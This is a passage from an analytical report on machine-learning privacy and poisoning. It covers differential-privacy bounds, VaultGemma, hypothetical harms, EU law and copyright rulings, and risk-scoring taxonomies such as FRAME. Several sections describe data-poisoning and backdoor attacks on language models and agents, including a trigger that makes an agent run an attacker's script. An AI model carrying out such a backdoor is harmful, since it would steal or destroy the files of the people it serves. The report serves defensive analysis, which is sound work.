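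Combining attacks also does not help an attacker who already has what the first attack would provide. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal a copy before attacking the training data.

### What differential privacy guarantees for one record

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training algorithm $T$, on datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible results, it requires that

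$$\Pr[T(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D')\in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A small ε means that one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions, and developers choose a value so low that it usually makes no practical difference.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. They calculate each example's gradient separately, shorten any that is longer than a limit $C$, add the gradients up, and add random noise in proportion to $C$. The limit restricts how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides whether that example was included. The noise also makes the model worse, so developers use very large batches to keep it small compared with the sum of the gradients.

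The bound on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for a certain record. If the record was in the training set, the probability of getting such a model is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

This table leaves out δ. The last column assumes that 1% of the candidates are members.

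| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 and 0.1% false positives, the formula gives a maximum of 298%, which is no limit at all. Salem and colleagues give a related bound on the attacker's advantage:

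$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Under ε-differential privacy, the true positive rate of a membership inference attack can exceed its false positive rate by at most about 0.46 for ε = 1, 0.76 for ε = 2 and 0.999 for ε = 8. These limits apply to any attacker, and real attacks may fall far below them. A model trained with ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this at that ε.

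The same value of ε can still give useful protection against extraction. Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in one training record and nowhere else. If the model is trained without that record, an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. With ε = 8, training on the record raises this chance to at most about three in a million, plus δ. An attacker with 1,000 guesses would succeed at most about 0.3% of the time, again plus δ. Membership inference lacks this margin because a yes-or-no guess is already right half the time.

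The differential privacy guarantee applies to every dataset, including a poisoned one. With ε = 1, an attacker who adds mislabelled copies of a target could identify at most 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however many copies they add. Tramèr and colleagues reached 59% without this protection. The guarantee would also hold if a supplier had altered the pretrained weights, provided the hospital does the fine-tuning itself with a sound implementation.

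Limiting each example's influence without adding noise is less reliable. When Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss of each example, adding more than one mislabelled copy became counterproductive for the attacker, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A cap a thousand times stricter reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but model accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning still tripled the attack's success at low false-positive rates.

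### Records, sequences and people

A value of ε means little without the unit it protects. The Boston X-ray dataset has almost six images per patient. If a hospital trains with ε = 1 for each image, removing a patient with six images can change the probabilities by a factor of $e$ per image, or $e^6$ ≈ 403 in total. An attacker could then in principle find 40% of such patients at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 0.27% if ε = 1 applied to each patient.

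To protect the patient directly, the hospital would have to limit the combined influence of all the patient's images. That requires knowing which images belong to the same patient. Patient numbers make this easy, but grouping web text by person is hard because one person may appear under several names on thousands of pages.

The same multiplication explains why differential privacy does little against property inference. Raising the share of women in a dataset of 1,000 people from 50% to 60% means replacing 100 records, so with ε = 1 the factor is $e^{100}$.

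### What it guarantees against poisoning

If a training set contains $k$ poisoned records, repeating the argument $k$ times gives

$$\Pr[\text{bad behaviour} \mid k \text{ poisons}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{bad behaviour} \mid \text{clean}] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With 10 poisoned records and ε = 0.1, the factor is $e^1$. If clean training produces a bad behaviour 1% of the time, poisoned training does so at most about 2.7% of the time, which is a useful guarantee. A backdoor that made language models output gibberish was planted with 250 records. With that many records and ε = 1, the factor is $e^{250}$, a number with 109 digits, so there is no guarantee even if a clean model would almost never show the behaviour. To keep the factor at $e^1$ for 250 records, a developer would need ε = 0.004.

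Differential privacy is therefore much better at protecting one person's record from an attacker who poisons the data than at protecting the model's behaviour. Protecting the record involves comparing two training runs that both include all the poison and differ only in that record, whereas protecting the model's behaviour involves comparing runs that differ in every poisoned record.

Certified defences that partition the training data scale better with the number of poisons than differential privacy does, because each poison can corrupt only one model. Differentially private training may still weaken a backdoor in practice, since it shortens unusually large gradients and adds noise. But an attacker can respond by planting more copies of the poison, and each extra copy also weakens the guarantee that differential privacy gives against the attack.

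### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, is the best-known language model with this protection from the start of training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model of its kind at its release. Researchers were still using it to study private pretraining in 2026, as in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

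Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker who tests whether one sequence was in the training data can therefore find at most 7.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The guarantee can be weaker for a whole document, because a long document spans several sequences and the training mix could include a document up to seven times, with each repetition counting as a separate unit. For a short text that appears seven times, the membership bound rises to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times the false positive rate, which makes it useless. Careful deduplication would bring the guarantee closer to one for whole documents.

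The guarantee is also far too weak to rule out poisoning. The 250 documents used for the gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 sequences, so the factor would be about $e^{820}$.

Training required unusually large batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps. That is roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the dataset. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need only about 20 billion.

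The cost in quality was considerable. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and with a GPT-2 model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

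Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. In the standard extraction test, run on about a million training passages, it produced no exact or near matches, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy produced some. As with books, a longer prefix or repeated sampling might uncover some memorised text, but the result is expected for text that occurs only once.

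Besides doing worse on general-knowledge questions, private models tend to make up false facts rather than just leave out those they haven't learned, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI, many of them on products newer than the model's original training data. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

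Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI were correct. After fine-tuning, the figure was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new subjects. The difference between ε = 16 and no differential privacy was not statistically significant, and the automated scores often disagreed with human judgements. But human raters also found fewer supported claims in the private model's articles.

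Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, and was often better for the private model. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to occur several times before a private model learns it. In a hospital, facts that occur only once or twice are often about patients with rare conditions, so a privately trained assistant could be least reliable where a doctor most needs help. A planted falsehood would presumably have to occur several times too, but an attacker can insert it repeatedly.

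### Defences that get in each other's way

Removing outliers is a standard way to sanitise a training set against poison. It also removes the records that are easiest to detect, but it may weaken the privacy of those that remain, because whether a record is an outlier depends on the other records. Suppose a hospital has five scans of a rare condition and a filter removes the three strangest. The remaining two have fewer similar scans around them, so the model may memorise them more closely. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues relies on the same dependence, as it exposes an ordinary image without altering it. Borkar and colleagues found that leaving out some people's details made a language model memorise those of others, which suggests that this also happens without an attacker. A developer would therefore need to audit the remaining records again after removing outliers.

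To trace a poisoned report, a hospital needs provenance records showing who wrote it, who changed it, which patient it concerns and which training runs included it. But anyone who can read those records can look up whether a patient was in the training set, with no false positives and without querying the model. Replacing names with pseudonyms helps only partly. Oualha notes that many jurisdictions may treat pseudonyms as personal data, and the table linking them to names also needs protection.

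Deletion can require even more record-keeping. Oualha describes *amnesic unlearning*, in which the developer saves every update to the model's weights with a list of the examples behind it, and later reverses the updates that involved a deleted record. The saved updates take up a lot of space. Attackers in federated learning also reconstruct patients' records from this kind of data, so a hospital that keeps the updates to honour deletion requests has another archive to protect.

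In federated learning, a server can look for poison by inspecting each hospital's update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates. Hospitals can agree on a maximum size for each update and use cryptography to prove that they have kept to it, without revealing the update. This limits how far one hospital can move the model, but it doesn't detect a poisoned update of normal size.

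## The harms each threat enables and who bears them

Poisoning mostly harms people who rely on an AI system's answers or actions, while leakage and membership inference mostly harm people whose data is in the system, many of whom have never used it. A user may notice a bad answer, but a patient can't see what a stranger has learned about them from a hospital's model.

### A false medical answer

Suppose someone wants doctors to believe that a rarely prescribed drug is safe for patients with kidney disease. They plant the claim on web pages, a developer's crawler collects some of them, and a few get through the filters. The model learns the claim and keeps it through later training. Months later, a doctor asks the model about the drug, believes the answer and writes a prescription. The drug injures the patient, who may not know that the doctor consulted a model.

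Researchers have tested the early steps separately, as in Graf and colleagues' study of planted comments and Alber and colleagues' simulation of medical misinformation. These experiments end with the model's answer, so they don't measure how often a doctor would believe a wrong answer or a pharmacist would catch the mistake.

An employee who can upload files to the hospital's own retrieval store can skip most of the early steps. The assistant could repeat a false guideline the day it is uploaded. Only that hospital's patients would be at risk, but its doctors have more reason to trust a document from their own hospital than a claim from the web.

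### An unauthorised command

A poisoned agent can cause harm even if nobody believes its output. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted made agents download and run a script from the attacker's server. At an accounting firm, such a script could copy clients' tax files. The clients' data would then leak even though they never used the agent and the model had memorised nothing about them.

The script could also delete files, which the firm can restore if it has backups, or make a payment, which the firm may never recover. All this could happen within seconds of the trigger.

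### A disclosed record

A hospital might fine-tune an assistant on discharge letters and let all its staff use it. A nurse asks for a sample letter about a rare metabolic disease, and the model reproduces a real one, without the name but with the patient's age, village and job. The nurse recognises the patient as a neighbour from these details. The nurse wasn't attacking the system, and the neighbour will probably never hear about the leak.

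It is hard to say how likely this is because few studies have tested models trained on clinical text. Leaks from stored data, such as DeepSeek's open database of logs, require fewer assumptions. A leaked diagnosis can't be replaced, unlike a leaked password or secret key, which a company can replace in minutes.

Models can also attach false details to real people. The letter might combine one patient's village and job with another patient's disease, and the neighbour would still suffer from the rumour.

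The harm to authors and songwriters is different because their work is already public. Few people will extract a novel from a chatbot to avoid buying it, even if getting most of the text sometimes costs only a few dollars. Authors probably lose more when developers earn money from their work without paying for a licence.

### A diagnosis inferred from a patient cohort

Membership inference can harm people whose data the developer never used. For example, a clinic might release a model trained only on scans of people with an inherited heart disease. An insurer has scans of 2,000 applicants, four of whom were in the clinic's cohort, and runs a membership test that finds 25% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. The test would flag one of the four patients and two people outside the cohort. If the insurer rejects all three, two of them are denied cover because of a disease they probably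 don't have.

The insurer would need the same scans that the clinic trained on and would need to know that everyone in the cohort had the disease. It wouldn't need the test if its own doctors could recognise the disease on a scan. These conditions make the attack unlikely for most medical images. They fit genetic data better, as the attack on published genetic statistics showed.

The rejected applicants would get a letter that didn't mention the test. The clinic wouldn't find out either, because the insurer could run the test on its own copy of the model.

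### Comparing the harms

| Question | Poisoning | Leakage | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt? | Users, people affected by users' decisions, and the operator | People in the data, rights holders, and users whose chats the operator stores | People in a sensitive dataset, and people the test wrongly flags |
| How many at once? | Potentially everyone who asks about the planted topic or uses the trigger | Often one person per extracted record, but everyone in an exposed store | Only people whose records the attacker already has |
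| How soon does anyone notice? | Quickly if the system visibly fails, perhaps never if it gives a plausible false answer | Often only when the finder reports it | Rarely, because the attacker has no reason to reveal the test |
| Can anyone undo it? | Operators can delete documents or retrain models, but not reverse every action | Not once someone has read the data, except for keys and passwords | No |
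| Who may be liable? | The attacker, if anyone finds them, and perhaps the developer or operator under negligence and product liability law | The developer or operator, under data protection and copyright law | Whoever misuses the result, and the developer if the model counts as personal data |
| What is the evidence? | Real attacks on systems that learn from users, and experiments on language models | Real exposures of stored data, and extraction from commercial models | Research demonstrations, and precautions that institutions took because of them |

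The attacker's aim largely determines how soon people notice poisoning. Anyone could see from Tay's posts that something was wrong, but an operator might not discover a command backdoor until an agent had run the command.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, retraining the model can't fully prevent further harm from backdoors or memorised records, because other people still have copies of the old version.

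### Incidents outside the laboratory

Some of these harms have occurred outside research, as in the Tay and VirusTotal incidents. DeepSeek's open database also exposed users' conversations, although the exposure alone doesn't prove that anyone misused them. The patient injured by a planted falsehood and the insurer with a membership test are hypothetical. The studies behind those examples demonstrate single steps toward such harms, often on models that researchers trained for the purpose.

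*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, received between May and November 2025. Misuse, such as deepfakes, accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain attacks for 7. That leaves nine for all the other categories, including poisoning and privacy, so those two together made up at most 7% of the total.

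The count is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Some poisoning may be counted in the supply-chain category, which includes compromised pretrained models, and the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Huwyler suggests that bias and gradual loss of accuracy seem rare because companies don't disclose internal failures, and the same reasoning applies even more strongly to a membership test that leaves no trace. The count still shows that most reported AI incidents don't involve attacks on data.

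### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law protects the people described in the data, and copyright law protects authors and other rights holders. People who rely on a model's answers get most of their protection from rules on product safety and negligence. Poisoning and privacy attacks therefore lead to different legal disputes, even if both succeed against the same model.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a model trained on medical records counts as anonymous, its developer can use and share it without following the GDPR. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national authorities, when a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain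 data protection aspects* (2024).

Under the opinion, nobody can assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. National authorities have to decide case by case. For every person in the training data, two things must be very unlikely:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time, available technology and extra information an attacker would need. They must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model, so a developer can't rely only on restrictions in its public service. Some models can't qualify because of their purpose, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

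The EDPB accepts that membership inference can work in realistic scenarios, which is one reason why authorities should examine a claim of anonymity thoroughly. But its opinion doesn't set a true-positive rate or AUC above which a model no longer counts as anonymous. If an attack reliably shows that someone was in a rare-disease cohort, it reveals health information about that person, so the model could hardly count as anonymous. It is much less clear what an authority should conclude from an attack that does only slightly better than guessing.

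Because the risk must be very low for *every* person, a hospital would need to measure the risk separately for patients with unusual scans rather than rely on a good average score across all its patients.

Whether a model is anonymous also affects what happens if the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model contains personal data, a hospital that buys it should check where the data came from and whether a court or data protection authority has found a violation. The authority then decides case by case whether the hospital may use it. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and a successful extraction attack could harm them by undermining that claim.

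### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. This includes measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to fool a model and confidentiality attacks. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

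These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which included medical devices in the original Act.

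Article 15 doesn't compensate people injured by a poisoned system, but an injured patient could cite a provider's failure to take the required measures. The false medical answer described above might fall outside Article 15, because a general chatbot doesn't usually become a high-risk system just because a doctor asks it about a drug.

### Does a model contain the works it trained on?

In November 2025, a German and a British court reached opposite conclusions on whether a model stores copyrighted works.

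In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and that users are responsible for what they request. The court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this was a copy under copyright law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

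The evidence came from simply asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics or chorus, which was enough to get long, nearly exact passages, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court held that text stored as numerical probabilities is still a copy, and that GEMA didn't have to identify where in the model the text was. No membership test was needed because both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

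In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty accepted it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes part of the difficulty to Stability's limited record-keeping. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge decided it wasn't, because it doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

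The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics. Sookman (2025) points out in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* that the London judge relied on an expert's unchallenged account of why training doesn't store the images. That account may be right for nearly all the training images. But a general description of training can't rule out that a particular photograph is in the weights, as the results for famous novels suggest.

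Both losing sides challenged the findings on storage. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The London judge allowed Getty to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

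In July 2026, the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, whose AI model generates music. The dispute concerned six well-known pieces, according to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*. GEMA's prompts contained each song's title, style and original lyrics, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. This resembles the standard extraction test, with the lyrics in place of a prefix. Suno blamed the outputs on GEMA's elaborate prompts, but the court again found copies in the model as well as in the outputs. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno has to pay damages.

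If the Munich court's reasoning is upheld on appeal, developers will find it hard to comply. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests output filters, licences or retraining. A filter might stop ChatGPT from reproducing the songs, but it would leave them in the weights, and the court considers that a copy too.

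### Why a weak attack can matter in law

An attack that isn't profitable for a criminal can still give a data protection authority reason to doubt that a model is anonymous. With a very strict threshold, the attack that Jebreel and Sánchez tested found about one in 400 members. In a training set of 40,000 patients with one image each, that would be 100 people. A blackmailer would probably look for an easier target, but the hospital would struggle to argue that the risk was insignificant for every patient. It could reply that the researchers knew the true members when they set the threshold, and that an outsider wouldn't.

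The effect of an uncertain membership test also depends on who has the burden of proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that an ordinary membership test can't prove that a model trained on a particular text, which is a serious problem for a novelist suing a developer. This weakness is less help to a developer who claims that a model is anonymous, because the developer has to supply the evidence. An authority could reject that claim because of a test result that is too uncertain to prove the novelist's case.

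Copyright cases can also depend on a tiny part of the training data. In one case, reproducing nine songs was enough for an injunction and damages, yet a model that does this may look safe in an audit that reports the average extraction rate over millions of passages.

Not every attack demonstrated in a laboratory matters legally. If an attack requires a hundred pretraining runs, the developer can reasonably argue that nobody is likely to use it to find out whether one patient's record was in the data. That argument may stop holding while the model is still in use, because attacks tend to require fewer resources over time and the EDPB also expects authorities to consider technological developments.

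## Published taxonomies and risk-scoring methods

A hospital protecting a classifier must decide which attacks to address first. Published taxonomies can help it list the attacks, and scoring methods are meant to rank them. Most taxonomies cover poisoning prominently, but several include membership inference only under a broader heading or omit it.

### How the main documents sort the threats

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Their index first separates predictive AI, such as an X-ray classifier, from generative AI, and then groups attacks by goal. An attack can appear under more than one goal. For example, clean-label poisoning of a classifier can violate either availability or integrity.

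Backdoor poisoning counts as an integrity violation in both predictive and generative AI, but as a privacy violation only in generative AI. This makes sense because a backdoored classifier can do little except return a wrong label, while a backdoored agent with access to a company's files can send them to the attacker. An assessor who treats all poisoning as only an integrity problem would miss the theft.

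For predictive AI, the index lists membership inference alongside reconstruction, property inference and model extraction. For generative AI, it lists membership inference and data extraction, but not property inference. Vassilev and colleagues don't rank the attacks, so two attacks on the same list may not be equally dangerous. They also don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application.

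An assessor can still use the taxonomy to check what an attacker could do. For predictive AI, it lists control over the training data, labels, model, inputs and source code, as well as the ability to send queries. Assessors concerned with data may overlook source code, but someone who alters a software library used in training can plant a backdoor without changing any records.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the steps of an attack. It lists poisoning training data as a separate technique, and membership inference as one of several ways to extract information through a model's query interface, along with model inversion and model theft. Huwyler objects that ATLAS helps an engineer name a membership inference attack but not estimate what it would cost the organisation.

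The 2025 edition of the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from a non-profit organisation for software security, has one entry for data and model poisoning and another for the disclosure of sensitive information. A third, on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, covers both planted documents and leaks from retrieval stores. The list has no entry for membership inference. It also covers only applications built on language models, so it is little help with other systems, such as an X-ray classifier.

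In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which real-world data gradually diverges from the training data. It recommends provenance records and digital signatures, which help protect a dataset against tampering. None of its main risk areas covers what a finished model reveals, so a hospital that follows the guidance still needs a separate privacy assessment.

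LINDDUN, an established method for finding privacy threats in software, has seven categories, including linking data to a person and disclosing it. Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) report in *PriMod4AI* that these categories don't cover membership inference or model inversion, so they added a second collection of threats from about 30 publications and regulatory documents. For each flow of data through a system, their software retrieves relevant entries from both collections and has a language model identify the threats.

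In an example about stored data from a face recognition system, the software put unencrypted data transfer and model inversion in the same category, "disclosure of information". Encryption fixes the first but doesn't stop an attacker from inferring data from the model's answers. An assessor therefore needs to record the name of the attack as well as its category.

| Document | Poisoning | Leakage | Membership inference |
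|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Several types, under up to three goals | Reconstruction or data extraction | Separate entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Separate technique | Model inversion and leaks from language models | Part of a technique that also covers model theft |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Separate entry, and part of the entry on vectors | Separate entry, and part of the entry on vectors | No entry |
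| CISA, NSA and partners | A main risk area | Mostly protection of stored data | Not a main risk area |
| LINDDUN | Outside its scope | Data disclosure | Added by Savaliya and colleagues |
| Huwyler | Separate domain, overlapping with supply chain | Privacy domain | Same privacy domain |

### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that turns a system owner's answers into a ranked list of attacks. The owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions: 11 about how bad various harms would be, 18 about how easily the attacker could meet the conditions for an attack, and 4 about the system itself. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner doesn't need to be an expert on attacks. The method converts the answers about harms and conditions to numbers from 0 to 1.

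The calculation has several steps:

1. *Feasibility.* A table prepared with experts lists the conditions for each attack. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
2. *Success rate.* FRAME looks up how often the attack succeeded in published experiments on similar systems. If there is no close match, it uses less similar experiments and gives them less weight.
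3. *Likelihood.* FRAME multiplies feasibility $N$ by success rate $R$, separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. It then combines the two:

$$L = 1-(1-N_{\text{dig}}R_{\text{dig}})(1-N_{\text{phys}}R_{\text{phys}})$$

4. *Impact.* Shapira and colleagues describe an impact score that rises with the number of harms and with their severity $s_i$, which corresponds to

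$$I = 1-\prod_i (1-s_i)$$

5. *Risk score.* The final score is $10 \times L \times I$.

Suppose a digital attack on a hospital's classifier has a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.3 and one possible harm with a severity of 0.75. Its likelihood is 0.24 and its risk score is 1.8 out of 10. Separate rules set the score to zero if the attack is impossible. For example, an attack that needs the classifier's confidence scores gets zero if the classifier returns only "pneumonia" or "healthy".

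The success rates come from papers published in leading conferences and journals since 2010. A language model extracted the results, and a manual check of 50 records gave it an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than 80% of the records are about integrity attacks and 4% about availability, which leaves less than 16% for privacy. Over half of the publications are about computer vision. An estimate for membership inference on a hospital's language model may therefore be based on only a few experiments, or on experiments with quite different systems.

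The same success rate also means different things for different attacks. Blind guessing is right half the time in the standard membership test but almost never reconstructs a record. If a paper reports 60% accuracy for a membership attack and FRAME records it as a success rate of 0.6, a weak attack will look effective.

### How well FRAME did in its test

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were using. People who worked on each system answered the questions and then generally agreed with the highest-ranked attacks. Three experts on attacks against machine learning reviewed the results together and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average.

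The experts had already seen FRAME's rankings, which may have influenced their ratings. Asking them to rank the attacks first would have been a stronger test. They also gave individual ratings to only the top five attacks for each system, so the test provides little evidence about whether FRAME ranked any dangerous attacks too low. They suggested adding a question about the number of queries, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many.

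The differences in rankings between systems were plausible. For software that steers traffic in a mobile network, backdoor poisoning ranked first with a score of 7.0, because the attacker's devices supply data used in retraining. For systems that score product reviews and filter email, the top five included no poisoning attacks.

The scores for the email filter are harder to believe. The attacker in that test could only send emails and see whether they arrived. FRAME nevertheless scored reconstruction of the training emails at 6.2 and membership inference at 4.5. Reconstruction from a finished model usually requires its weights and nearly all the other training records, as described earlier. FRAME's table lists the same conditions for both attacks, so the feasibility score can't reflect how much harder reconstruction is. The experts still gave the email filter's top five an average of 8.8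 out of 10 for accuracy.

### What "high-impact, low-frequency" rests on

Huwyler's taxonomy is meant to help organisations put a monetary value on AI risks. It has nine domains containing 53 specific threats, and links the domains to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, legal costs and damage to reputation. An organisation picks the relevant threats, writes a concrete scenario for each, and uses expert judgement and past data to estimate how often each scenario would happen and what it would cost. A computer then simulates many possible years, and the organisation uses the results to decide how much to hold in reserve.

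Huwyler describes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk but gives no figure or source for this. The only frequency data in the paper are the 133 public incidents described earlier. They can't show how likely an attack on a particular system is, because nobody knows how many systems the reports cover. The counts don't include losses, so they provide no evidence for "high-impact".

The counts also depend on how someone sorts the incidents. The same file could be classed as a tainted open-source model, which belongs to the poisoning domain, or as a compromised pretrained model, which belongs to the supply-chain domain. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents fitted into the taxonomy, but its nine domains are so broad that almost any incident could fit. A better test would be how often two people agree when they sort the incidents independently.

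Even if the description is right, the suggested reserve could leave poisoning out. Huwyler's example is a reserve based on the 95% value at risk, the amount that losses exceed in only 5% of years. If poisoning hits a company once in 100 years and costs $10 million each time, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, but the 95% value at risk from poisoning alone is zero, because 99 years out of 100 have no loss. The 99.5% value at risk would be $10 million.

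### What practitioners fear

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning — Industry Perspectives* (2020). Poisoning was the attack that the organisations most often named as their top concern, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The interviews took place before most organisations used large language models, so the ranking may have changed.

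For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, whose concerns included unreliable decisions and leaks of business information. How serious the practitioners considered the threats depended on their prior knowledge of machine-learning security, so low concern about membership inference may reflect unfamiliarity with it.

The system owners in the FRAME test had concerns specific to their businesses. The review-scoring system's owners cared most about manipulated scores, which could mislead buyers and damage the platform's reputation. Privacy mattered more for the email filter because emails contain sensitive information and the company had legal duties. Such answers are good evidence of how much an attack would harm a business, but weak evidence of how likely the attack is.

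### Problems with the scores

*Multiplying ratings.* Answers such as "low" and "medium" have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the numbers that replace them are partly arbitrary. Suppose a hospital rates poisoning as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and a leaked record as medium in both. The order of the two threats depends on the scale:

| Values from "very low" to "very high" | Poisoning | Leaked record | Ranked first |
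|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Poisoning |
| 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Leaked record |

The number of conditions also affects the feasibility score. In FRAME, one poisoning attack depends on nine conditions, including access to the data, access to the labels and how often the owner retrains the model. A digital membership attack that uses only the model's decisions depends on five. If every condition gets 0.5, the products are 1/512 and 1/32, so poisoning looks 16 times less feasible only because it has more conditions. Multiplying also treats related conditions as separate obstacles. For example, a contractor who labels a hospital's images gets both access to the labels and some control over the training data from the same job.

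FRAME's rescaling makes it hard to compare systems or measure progress, because the most feasible attack always gets a feasibility score of 1, however difficult it is. If a hospital made every attack ten times harder, the top attack would still score 1.

FRAME scores each attack separately, which treats linked threats as independent. Its conditions for membership inference don't include control over training data, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that adding a few mislabelled images can make someone else's record much easier to detect. A hospital that lets outsiders contribute images could therefore get a membership inference score that badly understates the risk.

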